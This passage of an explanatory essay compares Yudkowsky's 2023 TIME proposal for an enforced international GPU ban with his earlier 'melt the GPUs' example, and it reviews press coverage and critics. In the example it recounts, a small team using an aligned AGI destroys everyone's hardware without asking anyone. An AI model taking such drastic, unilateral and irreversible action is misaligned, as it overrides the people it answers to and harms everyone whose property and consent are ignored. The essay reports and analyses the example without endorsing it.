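Yudkowsky became much better known for a different proposal to destroy AI hardware. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In a TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Yudkowsky explained why he had not signed it. He thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years or more, and that nobody would get to learn from a failed first attempt.

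Yudkowsky asked governments to shut down all large GPU clusters, limit the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI, and lower the limit as algorithms improved. There would be no exceptions for governments or their militaries. States would make agreements with one another and track every GPU sold. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he wrote, others should fear war between nations less than a breach of the ban, and be willing to destroy the data centre by airstrike.

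The article and the GPU example have little in common beyond the destruction of chips. In the example, a small team with an aligned AGI attacks everyone's hardware without asking anyone, whereas in the article states act openly, without an AGI, and use force only against those who break the ban. Yudkowsky also meant the article seriously. His denial that he plans to melt the GPUs was true in 2021 and stayed true, but somebody who heard in 2023 that he wanted to destroy GPUs would have heard something partly true.

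Press coverage focused on the violence. Futurism presented the article as a call to bomb data centres. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said that Yudkowsky wanted actions that would "inevitably" cause a wider war and kill millions or even billions of people. He had written that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of one. The headline therefore has a basis in what he wrote, but "inevitably" overstates his position, which was to accept a risk of war to enforce a treaty.

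Opponents of a ban also criticised this proposal. The essay *AI doomers will doom us* objects to the argument about nuclear war and then to the enforcement, which it argues would need an "all-seeing police state" with access to every data centre and with GPUs that report what their owners are doing. The essay is criticising enforcement by governments, but the same objection would apply to the nanomachines in the lasting version of the GPU example, which would need to see at least as much.

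Landau-Taylor (2025) made a different criticism in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, published in the political magazine Palladium. He argues that activists who fear AI have only sped up its development. He also thinks they can't explain why going slower would lead to wiser decisions, except for what he describes as Yudkowsky's plan to "wait indefinitely for unrelated breakthroughs in human intelligence enhancement". Even this hostile critic did not take melting the GPUs to be Yudkowsky's plan. His description is unfriendly but roughly accurate. Yudkowsky has summed up his message to humanity as "back off and augment", meaning that people should stop building more powerful AI until they have made some humans intelligent enough to solve alignment.

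A web search finds the GPU example only on forums and explainer pages, though it may miss uses in newspaper archives and academic papers. No article found so far confuses the example with the TIME proposal. The TIME article was easier material for journalists because it was short, public and sincere, while the GPU example came with a disclaimer and several years of forum argument. By 2025 they also had the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which MIRI reports reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. A newspaper profile from that autumn, reprinted by DT Next as *DoomsdAI*, opens with Yudkowsky telling the reporter there was a 99.5% chance that AI would kill him, and compares Yudkowsky to a doomsday preacher.

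No account has turned up of anyone losing respect for Yudkowsky because of the GPU example. The few people who have described losing respect for him give other reasons. One forum commenter dated the change to the TIME article, which struck the commenter as overconfident and likely to mislead the public. Another had considered him a genius working on the world's biggest problems, but noticed that he had been wrong about other subjects and gradually came to wonder what "Big Yud" was "catastrophizing about today".
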